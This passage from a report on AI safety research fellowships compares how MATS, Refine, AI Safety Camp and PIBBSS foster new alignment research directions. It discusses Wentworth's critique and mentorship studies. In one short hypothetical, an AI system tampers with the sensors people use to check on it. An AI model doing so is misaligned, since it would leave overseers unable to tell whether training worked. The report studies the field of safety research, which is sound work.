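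Timaeus's researchers have developed other uses of the theory. In *38.2* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland discussed how a version of the LLC for single components helped find a previously unknown circuit in a language model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measures how a model's components respond to small shifts in the training data, and groups pieces of text that cause similar responses. This produced 510 interpretable clusters in a 14-million-parameter model, 50.8% of which matched sparse autoencoder features. The overlap is reassuring because the two methods work so differently. The remaining clusters could be things autoencoders miss, or they could be less meaningful, and the number of matches doesn't show which.

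Murfet and George Wang then reversed the idea in *Patterning* (2026), which proposes choosing training data to produce a desired internal structure. If this worked in large models, it would be the most direct contribution to alignment from either organization, because developers could influence how a model solves a problem as well as whether it solves it.

### Relevance to safety, and what failure would look like

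Filan pressed the founders of Simplex on how a theory of prediction would make AI safer. Shai hoped it would give researchers networks whose internal structure is known, so they could test tools such as sparse autoencoders on them. He also hoped for better evaluations, but conceded that applying the theory to the largest models would take an enormous amount of work. Riechers added that understanding is valuable even if the news is bad, because it could show people why a technology is likely to go wrong.

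Filan also pointed out that dangerous AI systems act on the world, while computational mechanics mostly describes an observer watching it. Riechers agreed that work on agents was preliminary. Two years later, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers on the combined behavior of two simple agents that respond to each other. The networks represented a separate belief about each agent. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although this did not work for every process they tried. Two of the researchers also worked on Simplex's 2026 paper. The study extends the theory to data about agents, but it answers Filan's objection only in part because the transformer itself still only observes.

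Simplex was fairly open about how it might fail. In its 2024 funding request, Simplex named three risks:

- The details of particular network designs might matter so much that a general theory of prediction would be no use for interpretability.
- Real models don't predict optimally, and the theory applies most naturally to optimal prediction.
- The methods might not scale to the most advanced models.

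The results since then have reduced the second risk and part of the third. But the list had no deadlines or thresholds, so a funder could not have used it to decide when to stop. A usable criterion would be tied to a specific task. For instance, Simplex could predict the shape of a model's beliefs about some feature of ordinary text, such as who is speaking in a dialogue, before anyone looks at the activations. If several such predictions failed in models that handle the feature well, the theory would probably not extend far beyond artificial data.

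For Timaeus, the comparison by Ji and colleagues suggests a criterion. The LLC would need to reveal something about a model's development that measures of steepness that take less computation miss, and reveal it before ordinary testing does. A fellow could try this in ten weeks on Pythia's public checkpoints, using an ability that appears partway through training. One negative result would not refute singular learning theory, which is proven mathematics, but a series of them would be a good reason to stop funding the LLC as a safety tool.

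## Refine, AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS: programs that looked beyond established mentors' agendas

Simplex and Timaeus each began when someone happened to notice that a theory from another field might apply to neural networks. Neither got its founding idea from a MATS mentor. Other programs have tried to find such ideas deliberately. Refine asked newcomers to develop their own research agendas, AI Safety Camp lets fairly junior people lead projects, and PIBBSS recruits researchers from other disciplines.

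### Why Refine existed

Adam Shimi started Refine at Conjecture in 2022 and explained his reasoning in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). No existing approach to alignment looked to him like a full solution, and he thought that hard scientific problems had usually been solved through many partial attempts from different angles. But newcomers could get little feedback unless they joined an existing research direction. Shimi saw MATS and AI Safety Camp as apprenticeships in such directions.

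Refine was for conceptual researchers, who try to clarify what the alignment problem is and what a solution might look like. Shimi set applicants a work task and chose five people. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the program, which ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Participants got about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing, so the cohort's stipends totaled roughly $45,000.

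The plan began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers reason. For the next ten weeks, participants would come up with ideas, write them up, get feedback and try again. Shimi, the only regular mentor, hoped that a generalist could see the value and flaws in almost any approach without pulling people toward a favorite. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's agendas. By the end, each was supposed to have an idea that deserved six more months of funding.

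Five established researchers, including John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, agreed to look at some of the work and judge whether it was exciting. This made Refine a better test than most fellowships, because Shimi had said in advance what outcome he wanted and arranged for outsiders to assess it.

### Zero out of five

Shimi wanted researchers with "radically different agendas", and in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) he scored the program zero out of five by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

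The cohort published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. Paul Bricman wrote about tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones, and Chin Ze Shen wrote about treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem. Shimi found some of the posts exciting. All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had helped them more than what they would have done otherwise.

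He blamed the missed target on three things he could have done better. He had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists. Interest in AI risk was already common in both communities, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He should have put more weight on choosing people who could generate their own ideas, change their minds and cope with the strain of independent research. And the cohort spent too much time on his own frameworks and too little on finding holes in existing models of alignment.

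The advertising problem is probably the most serious for anyone looking for new directions. Better exercises can improve people's ideas, but five people who read the same forums will tend to start from similar ones.

Zero out of five is also a harsh score. Under the grades used for other projects, the two research ideas would count as new work inside existing directions, as do most of the fellowship projects in the earlier cases. Shimi was also judging in November 2022, only a few weeks after the program ended, so he could not count what participants did later. By about autumn 2023, one of the five, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had persuaded the founders of Simplex to try computational mechanics on transformers. Refine may have had little to do with that, but it had paid for three months of his time and introduced him to other researchers.

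### Why Refine ended

Shimi did not plan a second cohort. He thought that properly pursuing the goal of creating new researchers with new agendas would take more effort, that MATS was already training conceptual researchers well, and that his own research team at Conjecture was working on something more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal, arguing that it leaves the hardest question, what concretely needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation.

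The decision therefore depended partly on the result and partly on one person's view of how to spend his time, which is a risk for any program with a single mentor. Shimi had started Refine because MATS trained people in established directions, so deferring to MATS left much of that gap open. MATS's Incubation track for founders of new agendas is closer to what he had wanted, and it gives people more time.

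In 2026 another group tried something similar without requiring output. AFFINE, a one-month seminar on the foundations of alignment, brought together 30 participants and a changing group of mentors. The organizers thought that pressure to publish within months pushes newcomers toward easier questions. Participants learned mainly from each other, through an app where people could offer to explain a topic. Participants kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted from them, until the organizers said plainly that they didn't expect significant progress in a month.

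Participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10. Such ratings are weak evidence of new directions, because Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic and none of them met that program's target. AFFINE's organizers accept that they can't measure how freely people thought, which is what they care about most. Their planned fellowship for longer-term work would be easier to judge, because some participants would have time to turn a question into a research program.

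### AI Safety Camp's project leads

AI Safety Camp requires less originality than Refine did but lets far more people try an idea. A project lead needs only one earlier safety program or one year of a PhD. In a discussion of the camp's results, one of its organizers said its bar for leads is much lower than MATS's bar for mentors, which is why it can run so many projects. The drawback is that some leads are learning to run a project while their team learns to do research. Someone who leads a project one year may also join another person's team the next.

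AI Safety Camp's early 2024 edition had 130 participants in 26 projects, according to a funding appeal by the program. Topics ranged from agent foundations and interpretability to copyright litigation, which a MATS mentor would be unlikely to offer. An idea that a panel of experts would reject can therefore get a team at the camp for very little money. But if the project fails, the lead's inexperience is often as likely an explanation as a flaw in the idea.

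### The Arb evaluation

The camp's organizers paid Arb Research $10,000 to estimate the program's impact. Arb's directors had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organizers could comment on his report before publication.

Holton surveyed everyone who had taken part in any camp, and 24 people, about 10%, replied. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer, his team also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online.

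Twenty-one of the 101 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. Holton then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly changed because of the camp. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If no one who skipped the survey would have said the same, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

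He settled on a rate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence, and combined it with the organizers' proposed budgets and an assumed 100 participants a year:

| Annual budget | Share who become new researchers | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | $6,000 |
| $60,000 | 5% | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | $60,000 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle rows. With the survey's lowest rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. Even if all eight cases are real, chance alone makes the true rate uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

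The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, as it is for MATS. Holton acknowledged that some of these people may not have needed the camp. He had expected to find almost nobody whose career it had really changed, and was surprised by several clear examples. These are good reason to think the camp changed some careers, but they don't show how many.

The evaluation also counts researchers instead of ideas, and Holton did not try to judge the quality of the research. Outside grants are a better clue about research directions. Projects following on from the camp had raised roughly $600,000. The median funded project got $20,000 at first, and some got more than $100,000. These figures come from the camp's organizers, but if they are right, outside funders chose to support further work on some of these ideas.

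Survey respondents named AI Standards Lab, an organization that helps write technical standards for AI, as a continuation of work done at AI Safety Camp. The idea presumably came from the project's lead or team, since that is how the camp works. Standards bodies were already writing rules for AI, so the project was new work within an existing direction. The camp probably contributed mainly by bringing the team together and giving it a first project.

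Credit for Apollo Research is hard to divide among programs. AI Safety Camp's organizers list two of Apollo's founders and four of its employees as alumni, along with a founder of Leap Labs. Apollo also appears among the results of MATS and of Hobbhahn's 2022 grant, so adding up the three lists would count it three times.

The camp nearly closed in early 2024. Donors had pledged $7,000 through Manifund, but the organizers needed another $21,000 to run even a minimal edition the following year, in which they would help the leads get started and then let them work on their own. The organizers had run low on personal savings and warned that they would have to move on. The camp survived and opened applications for a 2026 edition.

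### How PIBBSS pairs outsiders with mentors

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship keeps the old name. The fellowship pairs researchers who study systems such as brains, ecosystems or economies with AI alignment mentors for about three months. Fellows know theory that few alignment researchers have read, and mentors can help judge which parts of it matter for alignment.

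PIBBSS accepted 20 of 121 applicants and recruited 14 mentors for its first fellowship, in summer 2022. Six fellows knew almost nothing about AI risk, so everyone joined a six-week reading group before the research began. By 2023, a typical fellow was finishing or had recently finished a PhD.

That year a handful of the 18 fellows worked on their own projects without a mentor. The organizers, Nora and Dusan, allowed this only if they were excited about the idea and had good evidence that the fellow could work alone. They thought it went well and saw it as a partial answer to the shortage of mentors. It also lets fellows test an idea without first finding an alignment researcher who likes it, although they still have to convince the organizers.

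Applicants to PIBBSS today don't need a project in mind. They develop a proposal and find a mentor over several rounds of interviews, so the applicant and mentor usually both shape the idea. That makes it harder to tell who originated a project than at Refine, where participants were meant to supply the whole idea themselves.

### Which outside ideas transferred

PIBBSS's organizers estimated in a retrospective that six to ten of the 20 fellows in the 2022 program had made interesting progress. They also found that some kinds of project did much better than others. About half the projects concerned agent foundations, complex systems, or the nature of minds, including digital ones, and roughly half of those gained momentum.

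Projects that applied another discipline to existing machine-learning systems had more trouble. For example, an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns must first decide what in the network corresponds to an organism or to natural selection, and nobody had worked that out well enough. Most of the fellows who managed it already knew machine learning, and mentors were less excited about these projects afterwards.

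This doesn't make the theoretical topics better research directions. They resemble questions that physicists, philosophers and neuroscientists already ask, so fellows could continue familiar work in the language of their own fields, and some might have done so without PIBBSS. The organizers also recognized that such work can make AI safer only indirectly. The machine-learning projects were riskier, but might have been more useful if they had succeeded.

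Outsiders could not easily check these judgments. Many fellows had published nothing by the end of the 2022 program, and one reader asked why the retrospective didn't link to the research it praised. An organizer replied that some papers had been submitted to journals or conferences, some projects were still under way, and others were mainly meant to inform the mentor. In 2023 PIBBSS asked each fellow for three progress reports and ended the program with a public symposium. The organizers were considerably happier with that year's output.

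Some lessons were still missing from the research record. One 2023 fellow wrote in the final survey that methods from computational neuroscience can't be applied one-to-one to interpretability, and that some may be of no use there at all. A full account of which methods failed, and how, could have saved the next neuroscientist who tried this several months.

### Two outside ideas

Gabriel Weil's 2023 project applied tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to AI. He proposed that AI developers be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm they cause even if nobody can prove they were careless. He also proposed punitive damages, payments beyond the harm done, to cover risks too large to insure.

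A hypothetical example shows why strict liability might not be enough. Suppose a company worth $100 billion wants to release a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $100 billion / 10,000 = $10 million, and the other $990 million falls on everyone else. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident. If courts added $9.9 billion in punitive damages for the small accident, the company's expected payment would rise by $990 million to $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the larger risk.

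Legal scholars had long studied liability and companies that can't pay for the damage they do, but few people in technical AI safety were working on these problems. The people running a program built around machine-learning mentors might never have come across them. Weil published the paper within months of the fellowship. Its legal proposal can only have much effect if courts or legislators adopt it, which is a slower and less certain test than any follow-up grant.

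The other example comes from the study of cultural evolution. In 2024 Aron Vallinder studied how indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a reputation for helping others, might develop among interacting language models. AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, accepted the work as an extended abstract, according to PIBBSS's 2024 retrospective. The PIBBSS organizers noted that the project fitted Vallinder's existing research path, so he might have done something like it anyway.

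Recruiting people from other fields doesn't guarantee new research directions. Two other fellows that year joined directions that alignment researchers had already started. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, found that sparse autoencoder features do not occur independently, contrary to a basic assumption about them. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, derived further terms in the formula that singular learning theory uses to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Both projects sound valuable, and both used rare skills. The organizers planned a better balance of research directions for 2025.

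### Failing to find ideas and failing to continue them

Refine fell short mainly in finding ideas. It had a grant and willing judges, and its participants had complete freedom, but they did not produce a radically new agenda in three months. More money for follow-up work would not have changed that result, but wider recruitment or a longer program might have.

AI Safety Camp's crisis in 2024 had a different cause, which was that it struggled to raise money to pay its organizers. Nobody had shown that its projects had run out of good ideas, and some were winning their own grants at the time. Funders may have doubted the quality of the work or preferred other programs. Either way, if the camp had closed, that would not have shown that junior project leads can't find new directions.

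Of the three programs, PIBBSS has done the most to support ideas after the fellowship ends. In 2022 its organizers suggested a longer program, of perhaps six months or more, for people developing new directions. In January 2024 they began hosting full-time research affiliates, though budget limits that year forced PIBBSS to drop the fellowship's closing retreat. PrincInt has since advertised two-year postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto. Slow theoretical work has a better chance in a two-year post than in a summer program. The fellowship continues, with a cohort of about 20 in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

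### Why the samples are too small to rank the programs

Of the organizations founded by MATS's 631 alumni, Simplex and Timaeus have the best claims to opening new directions. That is roughly one new direction per 300 alumni, though the count misses directions that never became organizations. At that rate, a cohort of five would have less than a 2% chance of producing one.

If Refine's approach had been ten times as good as MATS's, with a success rate of about 3%, a cohort of five would still have had an 85% chance of producing no successes. Shimi would have needed about 70 participants, or 14 cohorts of Refine's size, for a 90% chance of at least one success. PIBBSS has only recently become that large, with a little over 73 alumni.

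The programs have had so few successes that their ranking depends almost entirely on how people assign credit. Simplex is counted as a MATS success because Riechers was a MATS fellow, but Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate and Gietelink Oldenziel had been at Refine. If Refine got the credit for Simplex, Refine's success rate would rise from zero to 20%, far above that of any other program.

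## Do fellowships widen the range of alignment research?

Successes like Simplex and Timaeus are too rare to show whether fellowships widen the field, but researchers can also count the projects the programs offer. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg (2026) collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labeled each entry with research themes to see which themes the field was backing when it trained new researchers.

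### Counting themes

Lists like these have one advantage over published papers because mentors write them before the work begins, when nobody can use hindsight to make an ordinary project look bold.

A list of mentors' projects records what was offered, including some projects that no fellow took up. A MATS stream with five full-time fellows counts as one entry, the same as a part-time SPAR project. When a stream lets fellows choose their own topics, the list shows only the mentor's usual theme, so it leaves out the projects most likely to contain a newcomer's own idea.

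MATS's Winter 2024–25 figures show how much the unit of counting matters. A common measure of spread is the effective number of themes, where each p is one theme's share of the total:

Effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

This measure of spread is 5 when a program has five themes of equal size and 1 when it has only one theme. Across MATS's five tracks, it was 4.8 for the mentors who applied, 4.7 for those MATS accepted and 4.4 for the fellows. Choosing mentors hardly narrowed the spread. Most of the small drop came afterwards, because streams in the popular tracks took more fellows. A count of streams would not have shown this drop.

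### What a theme label can hide

Sorting projects into five broad tracks caps the effective number of tracks at 5, however original the projects are. Finer labels help, but they still group projects by subject, and a new research direction often begins within an existing subject.

Counting projects by theme can miss new directions within interpretability. Simplex and Timaeus both study what happens inside neural networks, so a reader would probably label their projects as interpretability, along with the many projects on sparse autoencoders. Established teams can also change course without changing their label. Google DeepMind's researchers still called themselves a mechanistic interpretability team after they gave up complete reverse-engineering as their guiding goal, so a count of themes before and after would have shown no change.

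Labels can also make old ideas look new, as with MATS's Biosecurity track, whose questions were often new only to MATS.

A second label for each project's starting point would help, such as the mentor's earlier paper, someone else's method, or a theory nobody had yet applied to AI. Project descriptions often contain enough information to assign one. These labels might show that a program with 40% of its projects in interpretability was more adventurous than one that spread its projects evenly over ten themes but based every one on a mentor's last paper.

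### The case that fellowships favor easy problems

John Wentworth, one of the researchers who had agreed to assess Refine's work, thinks most alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He spends most of the essay trying to explain how researchers ended up working on these problems, and he names MATS and AI Safety Camp as places where this starts.

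In his main example, two computer science graduates enter one of these programs. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard but sees that she is making no progress, so she moves to technical governance. Bob has some simple but concrete results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. This can happen even if nobody prefers easy problems, because progress is easy to see and importance is hard to measure.

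This effect could be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. In each round, 10% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones produce something visible, and only they continue. After one round, 10 people remain on hard problems and 60 on easy ones. After two rounds, 1 remains on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, so the share on hard problems has fallen from 50% to about 3%.

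The filter may be much weaker than that. MATS accepts roughly 80% of applicants to its extension, so most of the filtering would have to come from fellows' own decisions and from later grants and jobs. If 70% of people on hard problems and 90% of people on easy ones got through each of three rounds, the share on hard problems would fall only from 50% to 32%.

Applicants face the same pressure before they join a program. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of its interview with Ryan Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS in practice requires applicants to have some tangible research output. Someone who had spent a year failing at a very hard problem would therefore have trouble getting in, even if they had learned a great deal.

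Wentworth also describes a psychological cause. In his example, a newcomer called Carol notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If it did, researchers couldn't tell whether a training method had worked, so they couldn't rely on ordinary trial and error. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without reliable sensors, sees no place to start, and turns back to something easier. She then finds a reason why the easier work is useful, and her colleagues agree.

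He adds that AI companies tend to adopt whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing. If so, a fellowship run by a company would pass that theory on to its fellows.

His remedy is to recruit people with about as much technical knowledge as a "physics postdoc", because they can borrow tools from other subjects to find a place to start. He also wants them to form a community mostly separate from the current field. He had seen something like it at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

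In the essay, Wentworth assumes that the popular problems are the wrong ones and links to arguments elsewhere. He acknowledges that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. The model can therefore explain why a field becomes concentrated, but it can't show that the concentration is a mistake.

### Replies to Wentworth

Some replies corrected Wentworth's facts. He had blamed student clubs in the effective altruism movement for sending the field too many ordinary undergraduates. A commenter with MATS's figures replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programs, and that roughly half of all fellows were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations and posts on X. These figures weaken his account of recruitment but not the story of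 Alice and Bob, since professionals also need visible results.

A reviewer of the essay thought much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a correct preference for problems people can solve. Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard and central. If most of their lists are wrong, a researcher who stubbornly stays with a hard problem may spend years on one that doesn't matter. One commenter guessed that this kind of stubbornness had historically set alignment back as much as the attraction of easy problems had.

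Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, used the development of language models to argue that work that seems to avoid the central problem can be the start of a solution. Many experts on language had dismissed neural networks as shallow imitation that made no progress on real understanding. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was unpopular with many academics, but making such models larger turned out to be the way forward.

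Wentworth replied that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular, but he largely agreed with Gao about interpretability. He thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

This concession matters a good deal for fellowships because interpretability has been one of their most common subjects. It featured in 52% of the closing talks in MATS's Winter 2023–24 cohort, and 23% of fellows worked on it a year later. Wentworth's complaint about interpretability is mostly about speed, although he still thinks most individual papers in the area are poor.

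Two people who came close to his ideal also had reservations about the essay. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize ILIAD and had brought computational mechanics to Simplex's founders, agreed that theory was neglected. But he called the blanket dismissal of other work silly, and gave sparse autoencoders and debate as examples of good research. Adam Shai of Simplex said people who disagree with the mainstream have to show it by doing better work. He thought turning an idea into an experiment was one of the main ways to find out if it was wrong. Simplex had done this with a very small network, so a hard theoretical direction doesn't always take years to produce a visible result.

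Vanessa Kosoy, who had also agreed to assess Refine's work, gave another reason for the shortage of theory. She said that after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that had promoted agent foundations, in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was hopeless. If she is right, fellowships reflect a loss of confidence that began outside them, and changing their selection rules would only partly reverse it.

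In the exchange most relevant to a prospective fellow, a physics PhD student wanted to work on alignment but feared that MATS would lead to exactly the kind of research Wentworth criticized. One person recommended PIBBSS. Another thought that even a useless MATS project would teach the student about the rest of the field, and that the student could stop doing such work afterwards. (This commenter gave Wentworth's own MATS projects as examples of useless ones.) A third disagreed strongly, arguing that the program would use up the student's energy and surround them with people who expected a certain kind of research, so its influence would continue after it ended.

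Thomas Larsen's experience partly supports both views. MATS turned him away from infra-Bayesianism, as the third commenter would expect. But he was glad it did, and he later helped write AI 2027, which was not a standard project.

The selection model is the most convincing part of Wentworth's argument, though the size of the effect is unknown. Both sides expect people to leave hard problems, so watching them leave won't settle the matter. Wentworth would say they left because they lacked visible results, and his critics would say they had correctly judged the problem to be hopeless. Giving some people enough money and time to work without early results would be more informative. If most of them still left after a year, the critics' explanation would look more plausible.

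A defender of MATS in the same discussion similarly wanted a few people to get one or two years of support to explore different directions, and said a plan was in preparation. MATS's 6-to-24-month residency could provide some of this evidence if MATS records why residents abandon their ideas.

### An index fund with a few moonshots

Kidd defends the spread of research at MATS by comparing the program to an index fund, which buys a little of everything in a market instead of trying to pick winners. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he prefers not to hold strong opinions in public about when human-level AI will arrive or how to make it safe. MATS treats many theories on these questions as valid and supports work on all of them, along with "a few moonshots".

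Backing more than one theory makes good sense when experts disagree as much as they do about alignment. A program that backed only one could waste hundreds of fellowships if that theory proved wrong.

But an index fund holds each company in proportion to its size, so a fellowship that worked like one would leave the field's proportions unchanged. In an online comment about rejected applicants, Kidd estimated that the field had 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. If the total is 3,000, a theme that employs 1% of them has 30 people. A cohort of 120 fellows that copied the field's proportions would send about one person to that theme, and its share would stay at 1%. If MATS sent 12 fellows there as a moonshot, the theme would grow by 40%. Taking the 11 extra fellows evenly from all the other themes would cut the number of fellows in each by about 9%. Taking them all from interpretability would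 cut its number of fellows by about 40%, if it had 23% of the cohort as in Winter 2024–25.

MATS supports a research direction only if a prospective mentor applies with it and gets good enough ratings from the advisors. Whether the program widens the field therefore depends mainly on its moonshots, and MATS doesn't say how many there are. In Winter 2024–25, 13% of fellows worked in the mostly theoretical AI agency track, but this doesn't show how many worked on moonshots, because a theoretical project can be a small extension of a mentor's paper and an experimental one can be highly speculative.

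Some of Kidd's other comments could support a larger share of moonshots. He accepted that funders who expect a disaster by default might want to pay for many speculative projects, since the potential gains outweigh the potential losses. He also warned that short-term measures of success in AI safety might be highly misleading, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in extinction risk. Wentworth's point about Bob is similar: funders can see Bob's results, but nobody knows what they are worth.

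### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS divides researchers into three types. Connectors define new research agendas and often found organizations, Iterators develop an agenda through experiments and analysis, and Amplifiers help research teams grow. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary, Kidd said employers have historically wanted Iterators most.

An organization that is hiring usually already has an agenda and needs people to carry it out. Someone with a different agenda is a risk for a small team, however good the idea is. The people most likely to start a new research direction may therefore look like poor hires, and some may have to create their own jobs.

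A training program has good reason to follow employers' demand, since this helps its alumni find work. But even if MATS does this very well, it may still produce few new research directions, because most of its fellows will be learning to develop someone else's. A field full of Connectors, however, would have hundreds of agendas and hardly anyone to test them, and even Connectors need to learn how to run an experiment.

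The founders of Apollo and Timaeus shared a MATS mentor, so an ordinary stream can help future founders. A selection process that looks for Iterators will admit some Connectors by accident, but it is less likely to admit those whose best evidence of ability is an unfinished theory.

### Do researchers keep their mentors' topics?

Evidence from older sciences suggests that the most successful newcomers don't keep the topics they learn from their mentors, whereas much of the worry about fellowships is based on the assumption that newcomers keep them.

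*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of who trained whom for nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. These scientists published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. The study focused especially on mentors who won scientific prizes after the training, so during the training a prize couldn't yet help the student's career.

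They compared these mentors' protégés with similar scientists through coarsened exact matching, which sorts each characteristic into broad bands and compares only people who fall into the same bands on all of them. If one band were 50 to 100 papers, for example, two chemists whose mentors both fell in that band could be matched even if the mentors' exact counts differed. Matching makes the groups more alike in the characteristics the researchers measured, but it doesn't directly balance the ones they didn't.

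The protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to become stars themselves, and they were also more likely to pioneer their own research topics. According to Chemistry World, a star was someone who had won a prize, been elected to the US National Academy of Sciences, or ranked in the top 25% of their field for citations.

The most relevant result for fellowships is that protégés did best when they studied original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Brian Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that mentors pass on tacit knowledge (skills that are hard to write down), which students must then use to break new ground. He thought people pass on this knowledge best face to face, which would favor in-person programs such as MATS and Pivotal over remote ones such as SPAR.

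If fellowships work in the same way, a conventional first project is much less of a problem. Jesse Hoogland's stream was on deceptive AI, but he went on to build Timaeus around a theory from outside that stream. A count of fellowship projects would include his work as one more project on deception and leave out Timaeus.

The study may not apply directly to ten-week programs. Graduate students typically spend years with a supervisor, and may learn things that a fellow can't pick up in ten weekly meetings. A fellow may also write only one alignment paper, with their mentor, which would make their share of co-written papers 100%. Researchers would need to wait several years to tell whether the fellow had moved on.

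Cause and effect are also uncertain. Scientists who leave their mentor's topic may do well because originality helps, or because only very able people can risk leaving. Mentors with the best judgment may also attract the best students, in ways that matching doesn't capture. According to *Mentorship, memory, and honor* (2026), Ma and colleagues' models explained 34–44% of the variation in protégés' success, leaving more than half unexplained.

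The job market may also make it harder for fellows to leave a topic. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined Anthropic full time, and a company with its own priorities is less likely than a university to let a new researcher change subject. The study's mentors worked in large, old disciplines, where someone who left a topic could usually find another group to hire them, but alignment has fewer such groups.

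Working with a second mentor may help fellows find ideas that neither mentor would have had alone. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and other biomedical fields, who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. Their later success was more closely related to their postdoctoral mentors than to their graduate mentors, and those who combined ideas from both tended to do better. About a fifth of the fellowship participants in Christopher Clay's dataset had attended more than one program. They may benefit in the same way, although repeat attendance doesn't bring in new people.

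MATS could check whether its alumni move away from their mentors' research, at least for those who still publish, by comparing the subjects and references of each person's papers three years after the program with those of their mentor's papers. The narrow range of projects on offer would matter less if most alumni had moved far from their mentors' work. If most had stayed close, MATS's choice of mentors would be shaping the field for years.

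### How AI changes who runs the tests

AI systems now do some of the work that fellows used to do. Coding agents can write and run the code for an experiment, which is a large part of an Iterator's work, but deciding which experiments are worth running takes research taste. Around the start of 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people who think alignment depends on such taste would probably call AI systems nowhere near good enough. Models have improved considerably since then. If they still tend to reuse existing ideas, they are stronger as Iterators than as Connectors, though the gap could close within a few cohorts.

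According to The Cognitive Revolution, employers' demand for Iterators is starting to change as organizations grow and coding agents make engineering skill less of a barrier. A mathematician or biologist with an unusual idea would then need less help to test it, which should make it easier for programs to recruit from other disciplines. PIBBSS's fellows in 2022 often struggled to apply their own theories to machine-learning systems. A coding agent could now do some of that work, though fellows might still have to figure out for themselves which part of a network corresponds to an organism.

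Tests of new directions should also get cheaper. On MATS's Autumn 2026 terms, a fellow costs about $11,500 in stipend and $18,400 in compute. If AI halved the compute needed for the experiments, the total would fall by about 30%, not counting the cost of the AI model itself. Further efficiency gains would save less, because the stipend stays the same. Speed could matter more, since a fellow who could test three directions instead of one in ten weeks would bring the original cost of $29,900 down to about $10,000 per direction.

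Making results easier to produce also changes how much programs can learn from them. In the invented example from the first section, 10% of directions were promising, and a short project succeeded in 60% of those and 20% of the others. Suppose AI raised these success rates to 90% and 60%, because a model can produce a decent paper on almost any direction. After a success, the chance that the direction is promising would be only 14%, down from 25%. After a failure, it would be about 3%, down from 5%, because the fellow's inexperience would be a less likely explanation. Programs would learn less from each success and more from each failure, so publishing the failures would become more important.

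Whether AI widens the range of ideas is harder to predict. If fellows in every program ask the same few models what to work on, and the models mostly suggest existing ideas, the fellows' projects could become more alike. One commenter on Wentworth's essay expected models to favor problems with quick results, as researchers do, because the models would be better at ordinary experimental safety work than at the core problems.

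Kidd thinks people should develop alignment plans that would take decades of human work, even if human-level AI is only a few years away. Large numbers of AI systems might compress those decades into a short period, so people could hand the plans over once the systems are good enough. This gives a program a reason to put fellows on theories that won't produce results during the fellowship or for some time afterwards. The approach works only if those AI systems are trustworthy, and Kidd acknowledges that some critics think any system useful enough for this work would already be dangerous.

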